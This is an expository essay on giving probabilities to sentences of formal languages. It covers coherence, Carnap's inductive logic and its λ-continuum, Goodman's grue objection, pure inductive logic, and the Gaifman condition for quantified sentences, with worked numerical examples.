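# Assigning probabilities to logical sentences, from Carnap and Gaifman to logical induction

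## What does it mean to give a sentence a probability?

Probability theory usually assigns numbers to events, such as a coin landing heads or a patient recovering. In a smaller body of work, on the border of logic, philosophy and computer science, researchers assign them to the sentences of a formal language and ask what number each sentence should have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began this programme in the 1940s with very simple languages. In the 1960s the logician Haim Gaifman, and then Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, extended it to languages with the words "all" and "some". From 2012 it was taken up by researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. They worked in agent foundations, the part of alignment research that studies idealized reasoners and agents mathematically. They wanted to know how a reasoner should treat mathematical claims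 it has not yet proved. In 2016 they developed logical induction, a method that sets probabilities for such claims roughly as a betting market sets prices.

Most people asked to guess the digit of π in decimal place 10^100 would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. Nobody has the computing power to find the answer. But as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the digit isn't random, because arithmetic already determines it. Whether a theory of probability allows that 1/10 depends on what it means to give a sentence a probability, and explaining that takes a little logic.

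### Sentences, models and proofs

A first-order language is a stock of symbols with a grammar. It has names for individual things, predicates for properties and relations, often function symbols such as +, and variables such as x and y. It also has the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and two quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists". ("A implies B" has a narrow meaning here: it is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case.)

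A sentence is a formula with no free variables, which are variables that no quantifier governs. For example, a language might have numerals as names and one predicate H, where H(n) means that toss n of a coin lands heads. Gaifman and Snir (1982) use nearly the same example in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. In this language, H(13) and "for all x, H(x)" are sentences. H(x) by itself is only a formula, because x is free, and it is neither true nor false until someone puts a number in place of x.

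A model interprets the symbols by specifying a collection of things for the variables to range over and what every name, predicate and function symbol stands for. This determines whether each sentence is true. For example, one model of the coin language has every toss landing heads, and another has heads on the first four tosses and tails on the rest. Gaifman and Snir call their models "worlds", which is a good way to think of them. Two sentences are equivalent when they are true in exactly the same models.

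Proof is a matter of symbols alone. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so that a computer can check it. A set of axioms is consistent if nobody can prove a contradiction from it. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 joins proof to truth: a sentence has a proof from given axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms. One consequence is that consistent axioms always have a model. A theory, meaning a set of axioms together with everything they prove, is complete if it proves either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ. (Greek letters stand for arbitrary sentences.)

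### Coherence

Now let P give every sentence a number from 0 to 1. Yuan calls P coherent if it obeys these rules, where ⊤ is some sentence that is true in every model:

- P(⊤) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

The familiar laws of probability follow from these rules. Setting φ to ⊤ in the third rule gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. A contradiction is equivalent to "not ⊤", so its probability is 0. If ψ follows logically from φ, then "ψ and φ" is equivalent to φ, so P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ and not φ). The last term cannot be negative, so P(ψ) is at least P(φ). A reasoner who accepts the axioms of some theory also requires each axiom to have probability 1, and every theorem then has probability 1 too.

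The second rule, about equivalent sentences, is easy to overlook. An early draft of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a paper from alignment research, omitted it and instead listed a rule that contradictions get probability 0. Readers of an online commentary, *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, found that they could not derive even P(φ and ψ) = P(ψ and φ) from the draft's list, and they concluded that the omitted rule has to be an axiom. They were right, because we can combine several different coherent assignments by letting the leftmost component of each "and" sentence determine which assignment supplies its probability. Every rule on the draft's list still holds, but swapping φ and ψ can change the value.

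A theorem shows that P satisfies the three rules, and so is coherent, exactly when there is a probability measure on models such that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a model drawn at random. Yuan believes the theorem is Gaifman's.

One half follows almost immediately. The models in which φ is true divide into those in which ψ is also true and those in which it is not, which gives the third rule. The other half requires building the measure from P, and the *Walkthrough* sketches how. The construction uses conditional probability, where P(φ given ψ) is P(φ and ψ) divided by P(ψ), provided that P(ψ) is above 0. It goes through a list of all the sentences of the language, starting with no commitments. Whenever the commitments so far leave a sentence open, the construction adds either the sentence or its negation, and the chance of adding the sentence is its conditional probability given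 those commitments. Going through the whole infinite list produces a complete and consistent theory, which has a model by Gödel's completeness theorem.

It remains to check that φ comes out true in a fraction P(φ) of all runs. Each step may raise or lower the conditional probability of φ, but its average over the random choice equals its value before the step, which makes it a martingale. The conditional probability starts at P(φ) and stays at 1 or 0 once the theory has decided φ, so it must end at 1 in a fraction P(φ) of runs.

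A coherent reasoner is therefore like someone who does not know which model is the actual one but knows everything that holds in all of them, including every theorem, however long its proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

The mathematics has roots in measure theory. If we treat equivalent sentences as one object, these objects form a Boolean algebra, a structure whose operations behave like "and", "or" and "not". A coherent assignment of probabilities is a finitely additive measure on that algebra. Horn and Tarski studied such measures in general in *Measures in Boolean algebras* (1948), including partial measures and the conditions for extending them. Łoś studied the axioms of probability in *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (1955) and gave a theorem on the probabilities of formulas in 1963.

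### Sentences in place of sets

The standard foundation of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, assigns probabilities to events rather than sentences. Events are subsets of the set of all possible outcomes, and "and", "or" and "not" become intersection, union and complement. Gaifman and Snir's approach fits this framework. Each sentence corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, so a probability on sentences is also a measure on sets of worlds.

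Their answer is that sentences have a grammatical form, which sets of worlds lack. This form lets one distinguish an observation, such as H(13), from a hypothesis that quantifies over all tosses, and rank hypotheses by how deeply their quantifiers nest. Gaifman and Snir describe inquiry in these terms. A testing procedure picks the next sentence to check, usually a simple one, based on what the inquirer knows so far. The hypothesis being tested is usually more complex than anything the inquirer checks directly.

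Gaifman and Snir's main example is randomness. A typical sequence of fair coin tosses should have the properties that hold with probability 1. For instance, heads should come up half the time in the long run. No sequence has all of these properties, because any particular infinite sequence has probability 0, so being different from that sequence is itself a property with probability 1. A definition of "typical" must therefore require only the probability-1 properties in some restricted class. Set theory alone gives no obvious way to choose the class, but a language does, since one can take the properties expressed by sentences up to a given complexity. Gaifman and Snir show that two well-known definitions of a random sequence, by Per Martin-Löf and Claus-Peter Schnorr, come from two such choices.

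The approach makes statistical claims hard to express, as Bacchus (1988) points out in *Probability Distributions over Possible Worlds*. "Ninety per cent of birds fly" is about a proportion of birds, which is different from giving "all birds fly" a probability of 0.9. Gaifman and Snir had already suggested translating a statistical hypothesis into the sentence that the actual world is random with respect to some family of distributions. That needs a language with a good deal of arithmetic in it, so Bacchus's objection seems to hold mainly against languages with less arithmetic. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, proposes extending the ideas of Gaifman, Scott and Krauss beyond formal languages to reach the full expressive power of modern probability theory.

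Gaifman and Snir's own definition of a probability differs from Yuan's in two ways. It adds the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a quantified sentence to the probabilities of its instances. It also uses only worlds that share the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in empirical matters such as coin tosses, so a sentence of pure arithmetic always gets probability 1 or 0.

### How far coherence narrows belief

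The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* has a convenient example. Let A be "it will rain tomorrow" and B "I will get wet". From A and "A implies B" one can prove B. Suppose, though, that the premises are uncertain, with P(A) = 0.7 and P(A implies B) = 0.8. There are four kinds of world:

| A | B | A implies B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.5 |
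| true | false | false | 0.2 |
| false | true | true | q |
| false | false | true | 0.3 − q |

The implication is false only in the second row, so that row has probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first two rows add up to P(A) = 0.7, so the first has probability 0.5. The last two rows share the remaining 0.3, but the given numbers do not determine how it is divided. B is true in the first and third rows, so P(B) = 0.5 + q, where q is the third row's probability. Since q can be anything from 0 to 0.3, P(B) must lie between 0.5 and 0.8.

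George Boole posed the general problem in *The Laws of Thought* in 1854: given the probabilities of some statements, find the limits for the probability of another. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, brought the method into artificial intelligence, with an eye to expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. (His reference list has Carnap in it but neither Boole nor Gaifman.) For the case above he derives the bounds

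P(A) + P(A implies B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A implies B).

Nilsson uses the same procedure for larger cases as in the table. He lists every consistent combination of truth values, treats their probabilities as unknowns, and finds the smallest and largest probability the target sentence can have. With quantifiers the bounds are often looser. If "something is F" has probability 0.7 and "every F is G" has probability 0.8, the probability of "something is G" can be anything from 0.5 to 1, because there may still be a G in the worlds where the rule fails or where nothing is F. The number of combinations can double with each added sentence, and Nilsson thought the exact calculation impractical for even a dozen or so sentences.

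Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue for staying within the bounds. Suppose someone holds the two premises at 0.7 and 0.8 but gives B only 0.4. Let a ticket on a sentence pay 1 if the sentence is true. This person should be willing to buy a ticket on A for 0.7 and one on "A implies B" for 0.8, and to sell a ticket on B for 0.4, for a net cost of 1.1. In each of the table's four rows, the tickets bought pay at most 1 more than the ticket sold, so the person loses at least 0.1 whatever happens. No set of bets guarantees a loss for a coherent reasoner.

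But coherence does not determine which value from 0.5 to 0.8 to choose, and the choice can change what people conclude from new evidence. Two people can agree on both premises while one puts the spare 0.3 entirely on "no rain, but wet" (there is a sprinkler) and the other puts it on "no rain, and dry". If they learn that it will rain, both move to the same probability for B, 0.5/0.7 or about 0.71. If they learn that it will not rain, the first becomes certain of getting wet and the second certain of staying dry, though both remain coherent.

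Nilsson considers two ways of handling the gap. One is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions to the given numbers. It divides the 0.3 evenly and makes P(B) equal to 0.65. The other is to keep the whole interval and read its width as a measure of ignorance. This distinguishes a doctor who knows that a treatment works in half of all cases from one who knows nothing about it. However, intervals can widen when evidence arrives. Once the two people above learn that it will not rain, for example, the interval for B runs from 0 to 1.

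A reasoner needs a prior to get definite answers. A prior assigns a probability to every sentence of the language before the reasoner has any evidence. Marcus Hutter and colleagues ask in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) what probabilities other sentences should have, given the probabilities of some. They also use priors, building on Gaifman and Snir.

### What a program can work out

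A prior assigns probabilities to infinitely many sentences, so nobody can write it out as a table. It has to come from a rule, and for a machine to use it, the rule has to be a program.

A property of numbers is computable if some program, given any number, always stops with the right yes or no. A probability may have endless decimals, so the definition for probabilities allows a margin of error. P is computable if some program, given any sentence and any margin, stops with a number within that margin of the true value. P is computably approximable, a weaker property, if some program produces an endless series of estimates for each sentence that converges on the right probability. There is no guarantee of when the estimates are close.

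A probability assignment can be computably approximable without being computable. One example gives each sentence of the form "program p eventually stops" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A program can approximate these values by guessing 0, running p, and changing the guess to 1 if p stops. The guess is always right eventually, but while it is 0, this procedure doesn't show whether it is final. The values are not computable because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no program can decide for every p whether p stops.

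Sentences of arithmetic differ in a similar way. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all x, F(x)", where F is a property that a program can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. One counterexample would refute it, but no finite number of successful checks would prove it. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that F(x,y)", where a program can again check F. The twin prime conjecture, that for every number x there is a larger prime y such that y + 2 is also prime, is a Π2 sentence. Checking numbers one by one could not confirm even a counterexample to it, because one would have to check every number above x to show that x has no such y.

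## How did Carnap derive probabilities from a language?

Coherence leaves many probabilities open, and Carnap wanted to settle them by logic alone. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950, second edition 1962), he tried to define the degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h as a number, c(h, e), that depends only on what the two sentences mean. He modeled this on entailment. Anyone who understands "Rex is a brown dog" and "Rex is a dog" can see that the first entails the second, without knowing whether Rex exists. According to Fine's *Logical (Conditional) Probability* (1973), Carnap wanted a degree of confirmation to be something one could work out in the same way, without knowing which of the sentences are true.

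*On Inductive Logic*, Carnap's 1945 summary of his system, separates two concepts that share the word "probability". One is the long-run frequency of a property, which people find out by observation. The other is the degree of confirmation, c(h, e), that evidence e gives hypothesis h. If c(h, e) = 3/4 is correct, it is correct in the same way as a theorem of arithmetic, because e already contains all the observations.

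Carnap connects probability to entailment through the range of a sentence, which is the set of worlds where the sentence is true. If e entails h, the whole range of e lies inside the range of h. If e does not entail h, part of its range may still lie inside. Given a measure m of the size of ranges, Carnap defines c(h, e) as the fraction of e's range that lies inside h's. This is the ordinary conditional probability m(e and h)/m(e), so its value depends on the choice of m. Earlier writers, including John Maynard Keynes, had stopped at axioms that hold for every coherent m, and Carnap thought these alone "quite useless for application".

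### State descriptions and structure descriptions

Carnap's simplest languages have names and one-place predicates, such as "is red", but no relations. Different names stand for different individuals, and every individual has a name. A state description is a sentence that specifies which basic predicates each individual has. With one predicate F and three names a, b and c, there are eight state descriptions, from "Fa and Fb and Fc" to "not Fa and not Fb and not Fc". Each one determines the truth value of every sentence in the language, so m for any sentence is the sum of the weights of the state descriptions in which it is true.

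Carnap imposed two conditions on the weights. First, every state description gets a positive weight, which avoids ruling out any possibility in advance. Second, swapping the names of individuals leaves the weights unchanged. For example, if a and b are F, that supports "c is F" exactly as much as "d is F". Carnap argued that inductive logic, like deductive logic, should not discriminate between individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, W. E. Johnson had stated this symmetry condition in 1924, and Carnap had read the passage, taken notes on it and forgotten it.

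A structure description specifies how many individuals of each kind there are, but not which ones they are. Formally, it joins with "or" all the state descriptions that differ only by swapping names. For example, "exactly two of the three individuals are F" is a structure description made of three state descriptions. Symmetry requires those three to have equal weights, but it does not fix their total.

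Two simple choices remain. The measure m† gives every state description the same weight. The measure m* gives every structure description the same weight, then divides that weight equally among the state descriptions belonging to it.

| Structure description | Number of state descriptions | m† for each | m* for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three are F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| two are F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
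| one is F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| none is F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose we learn that a and b are F. Two state descriptions remain, one in which c is F and one in which it isn't. Under m† they have equal weight, so the probability of Fc is 1/2, as it was before we learned anything. Under m* their weights are 1/4 and 1/12, so the probability is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. If we had learned only Fa, it would have been 2/3.

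More evidence does not fix m†. Carnap considers the probability that the next individual is F after a hundred have been observed. Under m†, it is 1/2 whether all hundred were F, or fifty, or none. Carnap thought this ruled m† out, although giving every possibility the same weight sounds natural, and Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to have proposed it in the *Tractatus*.

A reasoner using m* learns because m* gives a uniform world more initial weight than any particular mixed one. The measure also allows weak arguments from analogy. If the language has a second predicate G, and we know that b is both F and G but know only that c is F, the probability that c is G rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

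The traditional justification for weighing alternatives equally was the principle of indifference, which gives them equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot seems to be 1/2. But those same cubes have faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot, so the chance seems to be 1/4 if we go by area, and 1/8 if we go by volume. Similarly, the principle doesn't settle whether to give equal weight to structure descriptions, as m* does, or to state descriptions, as m† does.

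Carnap rejected the principle in its general form. He found the reasons for symmetry between individuals compelling, but admitted that nothing in the definition of m* justifies giving structure descriptions equal weights, and that only the consequences could justify it. In the 1950 book he claimed only that m* might be better than earlier proposals.

Physicists face a similar choice when they count the ways particles can occupy states. If they count every arrangement of labelled particles, as m† does, they get Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics, which no known particles obey. If they count only how many particles are in each state, as m* does, they get Bose–Einstein statistics, which photons obey. Electrons follow a third rule, and physicists needed experiments to learn which rule applies to which particles. Carnap could reply that the experimental results belong in the evidence e, but the example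 makes it harder to believe that one way of counting is right on logical grounds alone.

### How fast should a reasoner learn?

By 1952, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, Carnap had widened m* into a family of measures with one adjustable number, λ. Suppose that each individual belongs to exactly one of k kinds, and that n_j of the n individuals observed so far are of kind j. The probability that the next individual is of kind j is then

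(n_j + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The example above has two kinds, F and not F, so k = 2. With λ = 2 and two F's in two observations, the formula gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, the value from m*. Setting λ equal to k always gives m*.

One can think of λ as a number of imaginary observations, made before the real ones and spread evenly over the kinds. The more of them there are, the longer the real observations take to outweigh them. Here is what happens with two kinds:

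| λ | Next is F, after one F in one observation | Next is F, after nine F's in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With λ = 0, the reasoner adopts the observed frequency, so after a single observation it is certain that the next case will be the same. An infinite λ gives m† again, which ignores the evidence. Values in between give the observed frequency some weight but don't rely on it alone.

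Bruno de Finetti proved that if there are infinitely many names, every symmetrical probability for one predicate F matches the probabilities for tosses of a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads, where heads means F. Under m† the coin is certainly fair. Under m* every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A larger λ concentrates the probability around p = 1/2, and a smaller one moves it towards 0 and 1. At λ = 0, p is either 0 or 1, so the coin always lands the same way.

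A small λ does well in a uniform world and a large one in a disordered world, and Carnap knew that for any two methods there are state descriptions in which the first does better than the second. In 1952 he compared changing one's inductive method to replacing a saw or a car that is no longer satisfactory, but later he preferred to choose on grounds of principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard complaint that any particular λ is arbitrary and so can hardly be a matter of logic. The complaint is fair, because picking λ means guessing how uniform the world is, and Carnap had wanted degrees of confirmation that do not depend on such guesses. He went on enlarging the class of measures he found acceptable, and his student Richard Jeffrey came to accept any coherent assignment.

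### Laws with probability zero

A language with n names and one predicate, F, has n + 1 structure descriptions, because the number of F's can be anything from 0 to n. "Everything is F" is one of them, so its probability under m* is 1/(n + 1). For a language with infinitely many names, Carnap takes the limit as n grows, which is 0. In terms of the coin, "everything is F" requires p to be exactly 1, and when all values of p are equally likely, any single value has probability 0.

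If the first s individuals observed are all F, the probability that all n individuals in the population are F is (s + 1)/(n + 1). A million favourable cases in a population of a billion bring this probability to about 1/1000. In an infinite population it stays at 0, and this holds for every λ above 0. A reasoner with such a prior is therefore certain that an infinite population contains an exception, whatever it has observed.

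Carnap replied that people who rely on laws do not need them to be probable. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics "very reliable" is betting that this bridge will not be an exception, or at most that none of the bridges built in the next thousand years will be. He is not betting that the law holds throughout space and time. Carnap therefore proposed to measure the reliability of a law by its instance confirmation, the probability that the next individual conforms to it. Under m*, after s F's and no exceptions, this is (s + 1)/(s + 2), which tends to 1 as s grows. For a law such as "all swans are white" he preferred the probability that the next swan is white. In a language with just the predicates "swan" and "white", this probability is 99/100 after 98 swans, all of them white. It is calculated directly from the observed swans, without using the probability of the law.

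For engineers this seems good enough. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a generalization is true, as mathematicians do with Goldbach's conjecture. (Carnap did not mean his symmetry for arithmetic in any case. He required it only where the names have the same logical nature, and numerals, which have an order, do not.)

Jaakko Hintikka took the other way out in 1966 and gave laws a positive probability from the start. His idea was to divide the weight first among the possible answers to the question which kinds of individual exist at all. With one predicate there are three answers: everything is F, nothing is F, or both kinds exist. In a simple version each gets 1/3, and within the third answer the probabilities are those of m*. After s F's in a row, the first answer still predicts the evidence with certainty and the third gave it a probability of 1/(s + 1). The second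 is out. In an infinite population the probability of "everything is F" is therefore

1 / (1 + 1/(s + 1)) = (s + 1)/(s + 2).

After 98 F's, the law has probability 99/100, whereas Carnap's measure gives it 0. Further F's also become more probable. After Fa and Fb, the probability of Fc is 15/16 rather than 3/4.

In the full scheme, a second parameter, α, controls how much weight the uniform worlds get. As α grows without limit, the probabilities of laws fall back to 0. Hintikka thus solves the problem, but only by adding another number that logic does not determine. His measures are also subject to a more general limit. Hilary Putnam found in 1963 that any computable method of this kind misses some computable regularity.

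### Which language?

Carnap acknowledged that a degree of confirmation is relative to a language. For example, under m*, Fa and Fb give Fc a probability of 3/4 in a language whose only predicate is F. If the language also has an unrelated predicate G, which nobody has checked for any individual, there are four kinds of individual instead of two, and two of the four are F. Carnap's general formula for m* adds the number of kinds that are F to the number of F's observed, then divides by the total number of kinds plus the number of observations. The probability of Fc falls to (2 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 2/3 only because the language has a word for G.

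The answer changes because m* ties λ to the number of kinds. If λ stays at 2 when G is added, the answer is still 3/4. Even with a fixed λ, though, the probabilities still depend partly on the choice of predicates. Someone who sorts marbles into red and not red starts with a probability of 1/2 for red, while someone who sorts them into red, blue and green starts with 1/3. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that science keeps changing its vocabulary as it progresses, so its progress would keep overturning the degrees of confirmation. Ray Solomonoff, who pursued a similar aim in the 1960s, had to choose a programming language, much as Carnap had to choose predicates.

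Nelson Goodman's objection is the best known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives it in its first form, from 1946, before he invented the word "grue" for a similar predicate. Somebody draws a marble from a bowl on each of 99 days, the last of them VE day in May 1945, and every marble is red. Call a marble S if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All 99 marbles are therefore S as well. m* gives the hundredth marble a probability of 100/101 of being red if the language's only predicate is "red", and the same probability of being S if the only predicate is S. Because the hundredth marble is drawn after VE day, it is S only if it is not red, so the second language gives it a probability of 100/101 of not being red.

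Formally, S is no more artificial than "red". The definition of S mentions a date, but somebody who starts with S can define "red" as "S and drawn by VE day, or not S and drawn later", which also mentions a date.

Another answer is that the evidence left out the dates. If we add a predicate D for "drawn by VE day", the contradiction disappears, since the language with R (for red) and D and the language with S and D describe the same four kinds of marble. But the 99 observed marbles then no longer affect the probability that the hundredth is red, because they are all D and the hundredth is not. Under m*, the probability that a marble is red given that it is not D depends only on observed marbles that are not D. There are none, so the probability is 1/2.

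In a response published in 1971, Carnap distinguished predicates that only describe, such as "blue" and "green", from those that also refer to a place or time, such as "grue". He held that inductive reasoning should use the first sort. He treated the choice of predicates as a problem for applied inductive logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that every account of science has to address this problem.

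This seems right as advice, but it gives up on defining logical probability from syntax alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the attempt to do that failed, and Goodman's marbles are strong evidence for that conclusion. Carnap's stated aim was to go by meaning, not just form, and "drawn by VE day" does differ in meaning from "red". But m* doesn't take that difference into account, so someone has to apply it beforehand, when choosing the language.

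Even with the right predicates, Carnap's languages were very limited, because they required basic sentences to be independent of each other. If "red" and "blue" are both basic predicates, state descriptions in which something is both red all over and blue all over get positive weight. Kemeny's *A logical measure function* (1953) removed this restriction by using only the models that the language permits. His measure also covers languages that quantify over properties and relations as well as individuals. It first gives each sentence a value that depends on the number of individuals, n. Kemeny ordered these values by how they behave as n grows, so two sentences can be compared even if both their values tend to 0. For example, if F and G are independent and every model counts equally, "everything is F" is true in 1/2^n of the models and "everything is both F and G" in 1/4^n. Both fractions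 tend to 0, but the first is always larger. For a language with one predicate, however, counting every model equally gives m† again, which doesn't allow learning from experience.

m* has a different problem with relations. With one-place predicates, the probability of a sentence such as "Fa and Fb" does not depend on how many other individuals the language names, and is 1/3 whether there are two names or a thousand. Rubin and Suppes showed that this fails for two-place predicates. Suppose a language has one relation R, say "admires". With two names there are 10 structure descriptions, and m* gives a probability of 3/10 that a and b both admire themselves. With a third name there are 104, and the probability drops to 7/26, about 0.27, although nothing about a or b has changed. Carnap had avoided the subject in 1945, partly because nobody then knew how to count the structures in a language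 with relations.

### Which symmetries can hold together?

Later logicians mostly stopped looking for a single correct measure. In pure inductive logic, they state conditions that a reasonable prior might satisfy and prove which of them are compatible. The predicates have no interpretation, so the grue problem does not arise. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská's 2015 book *Pure Inductive Logic* covers this work. Paris and his collaborators also extended many of Carnap's results to relations.

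If there are infinitely many names, symmetry between them guarantees that seeing an F never lowers the probability that the next individual is F. Humburg and Gaifman both published on this in 1971, and de Finetti's coin shows why. The probability of one F is the average of p, and the probability of two is the average of p². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the second F is at least as probable given the first as it was before. The probability may also stay the same, as with m†.

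Johnson's other condition is much stronger. It requires the probability that the next individual is of kind j to depend only on n_j and n. If there are at least three kinds, the measures that satisfy this condition and are symmetric between names and between kinds are exactly those in Carnap's λ-continuum. This explains why Hintikka had to leave the continuum to give universal laws positive probability. Under his measures, the prediction also depends on how many kinds have appeared so far.

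A more recent condition, Recovery, requires that further evidence can always fully cancel the effect of earlier evidence. The measure m* violates this. Before any evidence, it gives a probability of 1/3 that the first two individuals are both F. After one F and one non-F, the probability that the next two are both F is (2/4)(3/5) = 3/10. The balanced evidence has made extreme values of p less likely, and no later evidence can exactly reverse this.

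Some priors do satisfy Recovery. Suppose each individual is a toss of the same coin, with heads meaning F, and the coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. One head and one tail favour neither chance, so the reasoner returns to its original probabilities. But this reasoner never learns a frequency. If 60 per cent of a long series are F, its probability that the next individual is F approaches 0.8, and no run of F's can raise it above that. Among priors that give every state description a positive weight and satisfy the usual symmetries even as predicates are added, the only ones with Recovery are of this type, apart from m†, the limiting case where both chances are 0.5.

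To get as much symmetry as possible, Paris and Vencovská considered a prior that stays the same under every reshuffling of the possible worlds that turns each set of worlds described by a sentence into another such set. This prior gives "Fa and not Fb" probability 0. The sentence can be split into two cases, according to whether c is F. One permitted reshuffling turns the whole into the first case, and another turns it into the second, so the whole has the same probability as each case. Since the probabilities of the two cases add up to that of the whole, all three must be 0. The same argument applies to every pair of names, so a reasoner with this prior is certain from the outset that all individuals are alike. After seeing one F, the reasoner expects every other individual to be F, which is Carnap's λ = 0.

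## How did Gaifman, Scott and Krauss extend probabilities to quantified sentences?

Carnap calculated the probability of "everything is F" for each finite number of individuals, using a different measure for each number, and took the limit as the number grew. A reasoner thinking about an infinite population needs one assignment P for all sentences. If the individuals are named a1, a2, a3 and so on, what probability should P give to "for all x, F(x)"?

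Coherence only sets an upper bound on the law's probability. The law implies "F(a1) and … and F(an)" for every n, so it can't be more probable than any of these conjunctions. Their probabilities never rise as n grows, so they approach a limit, but the law's probability may be below that limit. In some models, every named individual is F but some unnamed individual is not. Assigning 1 to every sentence true in one such model and 0 to the rest is coherent, and it gives every instance of the law probability 1 but the law probability 0.

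Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, closed the gap by requiring equality:

P(for all x, F(x)) = the limit of P(F(a1) and … and F(an)) as n grows.

F can be any formula whose only free variable is x, including one with further quantifiers. The matching rule for "there exists an x such that F(x)" sets its probability to the limit of the probabilities of the finite "or" sentences. Scott and Krauss (1966), in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*, named this requirement after Gaifman.

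Gaifman's theorem applies to a language that has a name for every individual and, in the theorem's simplest form, no function symbols. Given coherent probabilities for the sentences without quantifiers, such as "a1 is F and a2 is not", there is exactly one way to extend them coherently to all the sentences of the language while satisfying the Gaifman condition.

### Why there is exactly one extension

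Gaifman and Snir give a proof for the case where the individuals are the natural numbers. There is at most one extension because the condition removes quantifiers one at a time. For example, the probability of "everyone admires someone", or "for all x there is a y such that R(x,y)", is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that each of a1 to an admires someone. That probability is the limit, as m grows, of the probability that each of a1 to an admires at least one of a1 to am. The last sentence has no quantifiers, so its probability is already known.

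If a separate fair coin decides each fact of the form R(a,b), the probability for given n and m is (1 − 1/2^m)^n. For every n, this tends to 1 as m grows, so "everyone admires someone" has probability 1. For "someone is admired by everyone", we take the limits in the opposite order. The probability that at least one of a1 to am is admired by all of a1 to an is 1 − (1 − 1/2^n)^m. For every m, this tends to 0 as n grows, so the sentence has probability 0. Every sentence is equivalent to one with finitely many quantifiers, all at the front, so finitely many limits are always enough.

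To show that an extension exists, Gaifman and Snir consider only worlds in which every individual has a name. The probability given to each quantifier-free sentence serves as the measure of the set of worlds in which it is true. A theorem by Constantin Carathéodory extends this measure to a much larger family of sets, closed under countable unions, provided that the measures tend to 0 in every shrinking sequence of sets with no world common to all of them.

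That condition holds trivially here. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, if the sentences in every finite part of a list of quantifier-free sentences can be true together, then some world makes the whole list true. A shrinking sequence of sets with no common world must therefore contain an empty set, which has measure 0. The set for "there exists an x such that F(x)" is the union of the sets for F(a1), F(a2) and so on, so the larger family has a set for every sentence. The Gaifman condition follows because the extended measure is countably additive, which means that the measure of a countable union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their measures.

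Function symbols require an extra assumption. Suppose a lottery has a ticket for every natural number, and the language has a function symbol for the winning number. On quantifier-free sentences alone, it is coherent to give each sentence "ticket j wins" probability 0. But by logic the function must have some value, so "some ticket wins" must have probability 1, while the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0, so no extension exists. Gaifman and Snir therefore require the probabilities of a function's possible values to add up to 1.

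### Learning a law from its instances

The Gaifman condition makes it possible to learn a law from its instances. Let q be the initial probability of "everything is F", and let p_n be the probability that a1 to an are all F. The law implies its instances, so the probability that the law and the first n instances are all true is q. After n positive instances, the law therefore has probability q/p_n. The Gaifman condition requires p_n to tend to q, so if q is above 0, the probability of the law tends to 1.

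The condition does not guarantee that the law starts with a positive probability. Under Carnap's m*, p_n is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0, so the law still gets probability 0.

A reasoner who wants to learn laws has to give them some weight at the start, as Hintikka did. Suppose half the weight goes to "everything is F" and the other half to a world where a fair coin decides each case. Then p_n is 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2^n). After ten positive instances, the law has probability

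(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2048) = 1024/1025, or about 0.999.

The next individual is F with probability 2049/2050. A single exception would reduce the law to 0 and leave only the fair coin.

How fast the law gains depends on what the other half of the weight is on:

| Positive instances | Other half on a fair coin | Other half on m* | Other half on a coin with a 0.99 chance of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.525 |
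| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.732 |
| 1000 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |

The theorem guarantees the limit in every column but gives no general rate of convergence. A rival hypothesis that predicts F almost every time takes a long time to eliminate.

Without the Gaifman condition, the law's probability may never approach 1, however many named individuals are found to be F. If half of the law's probability is moved to a world in which every named individual is F but an unnamed one is not, the law starts at 1/4. It never rises above 1/2, because the two worlds agree on every named instance.

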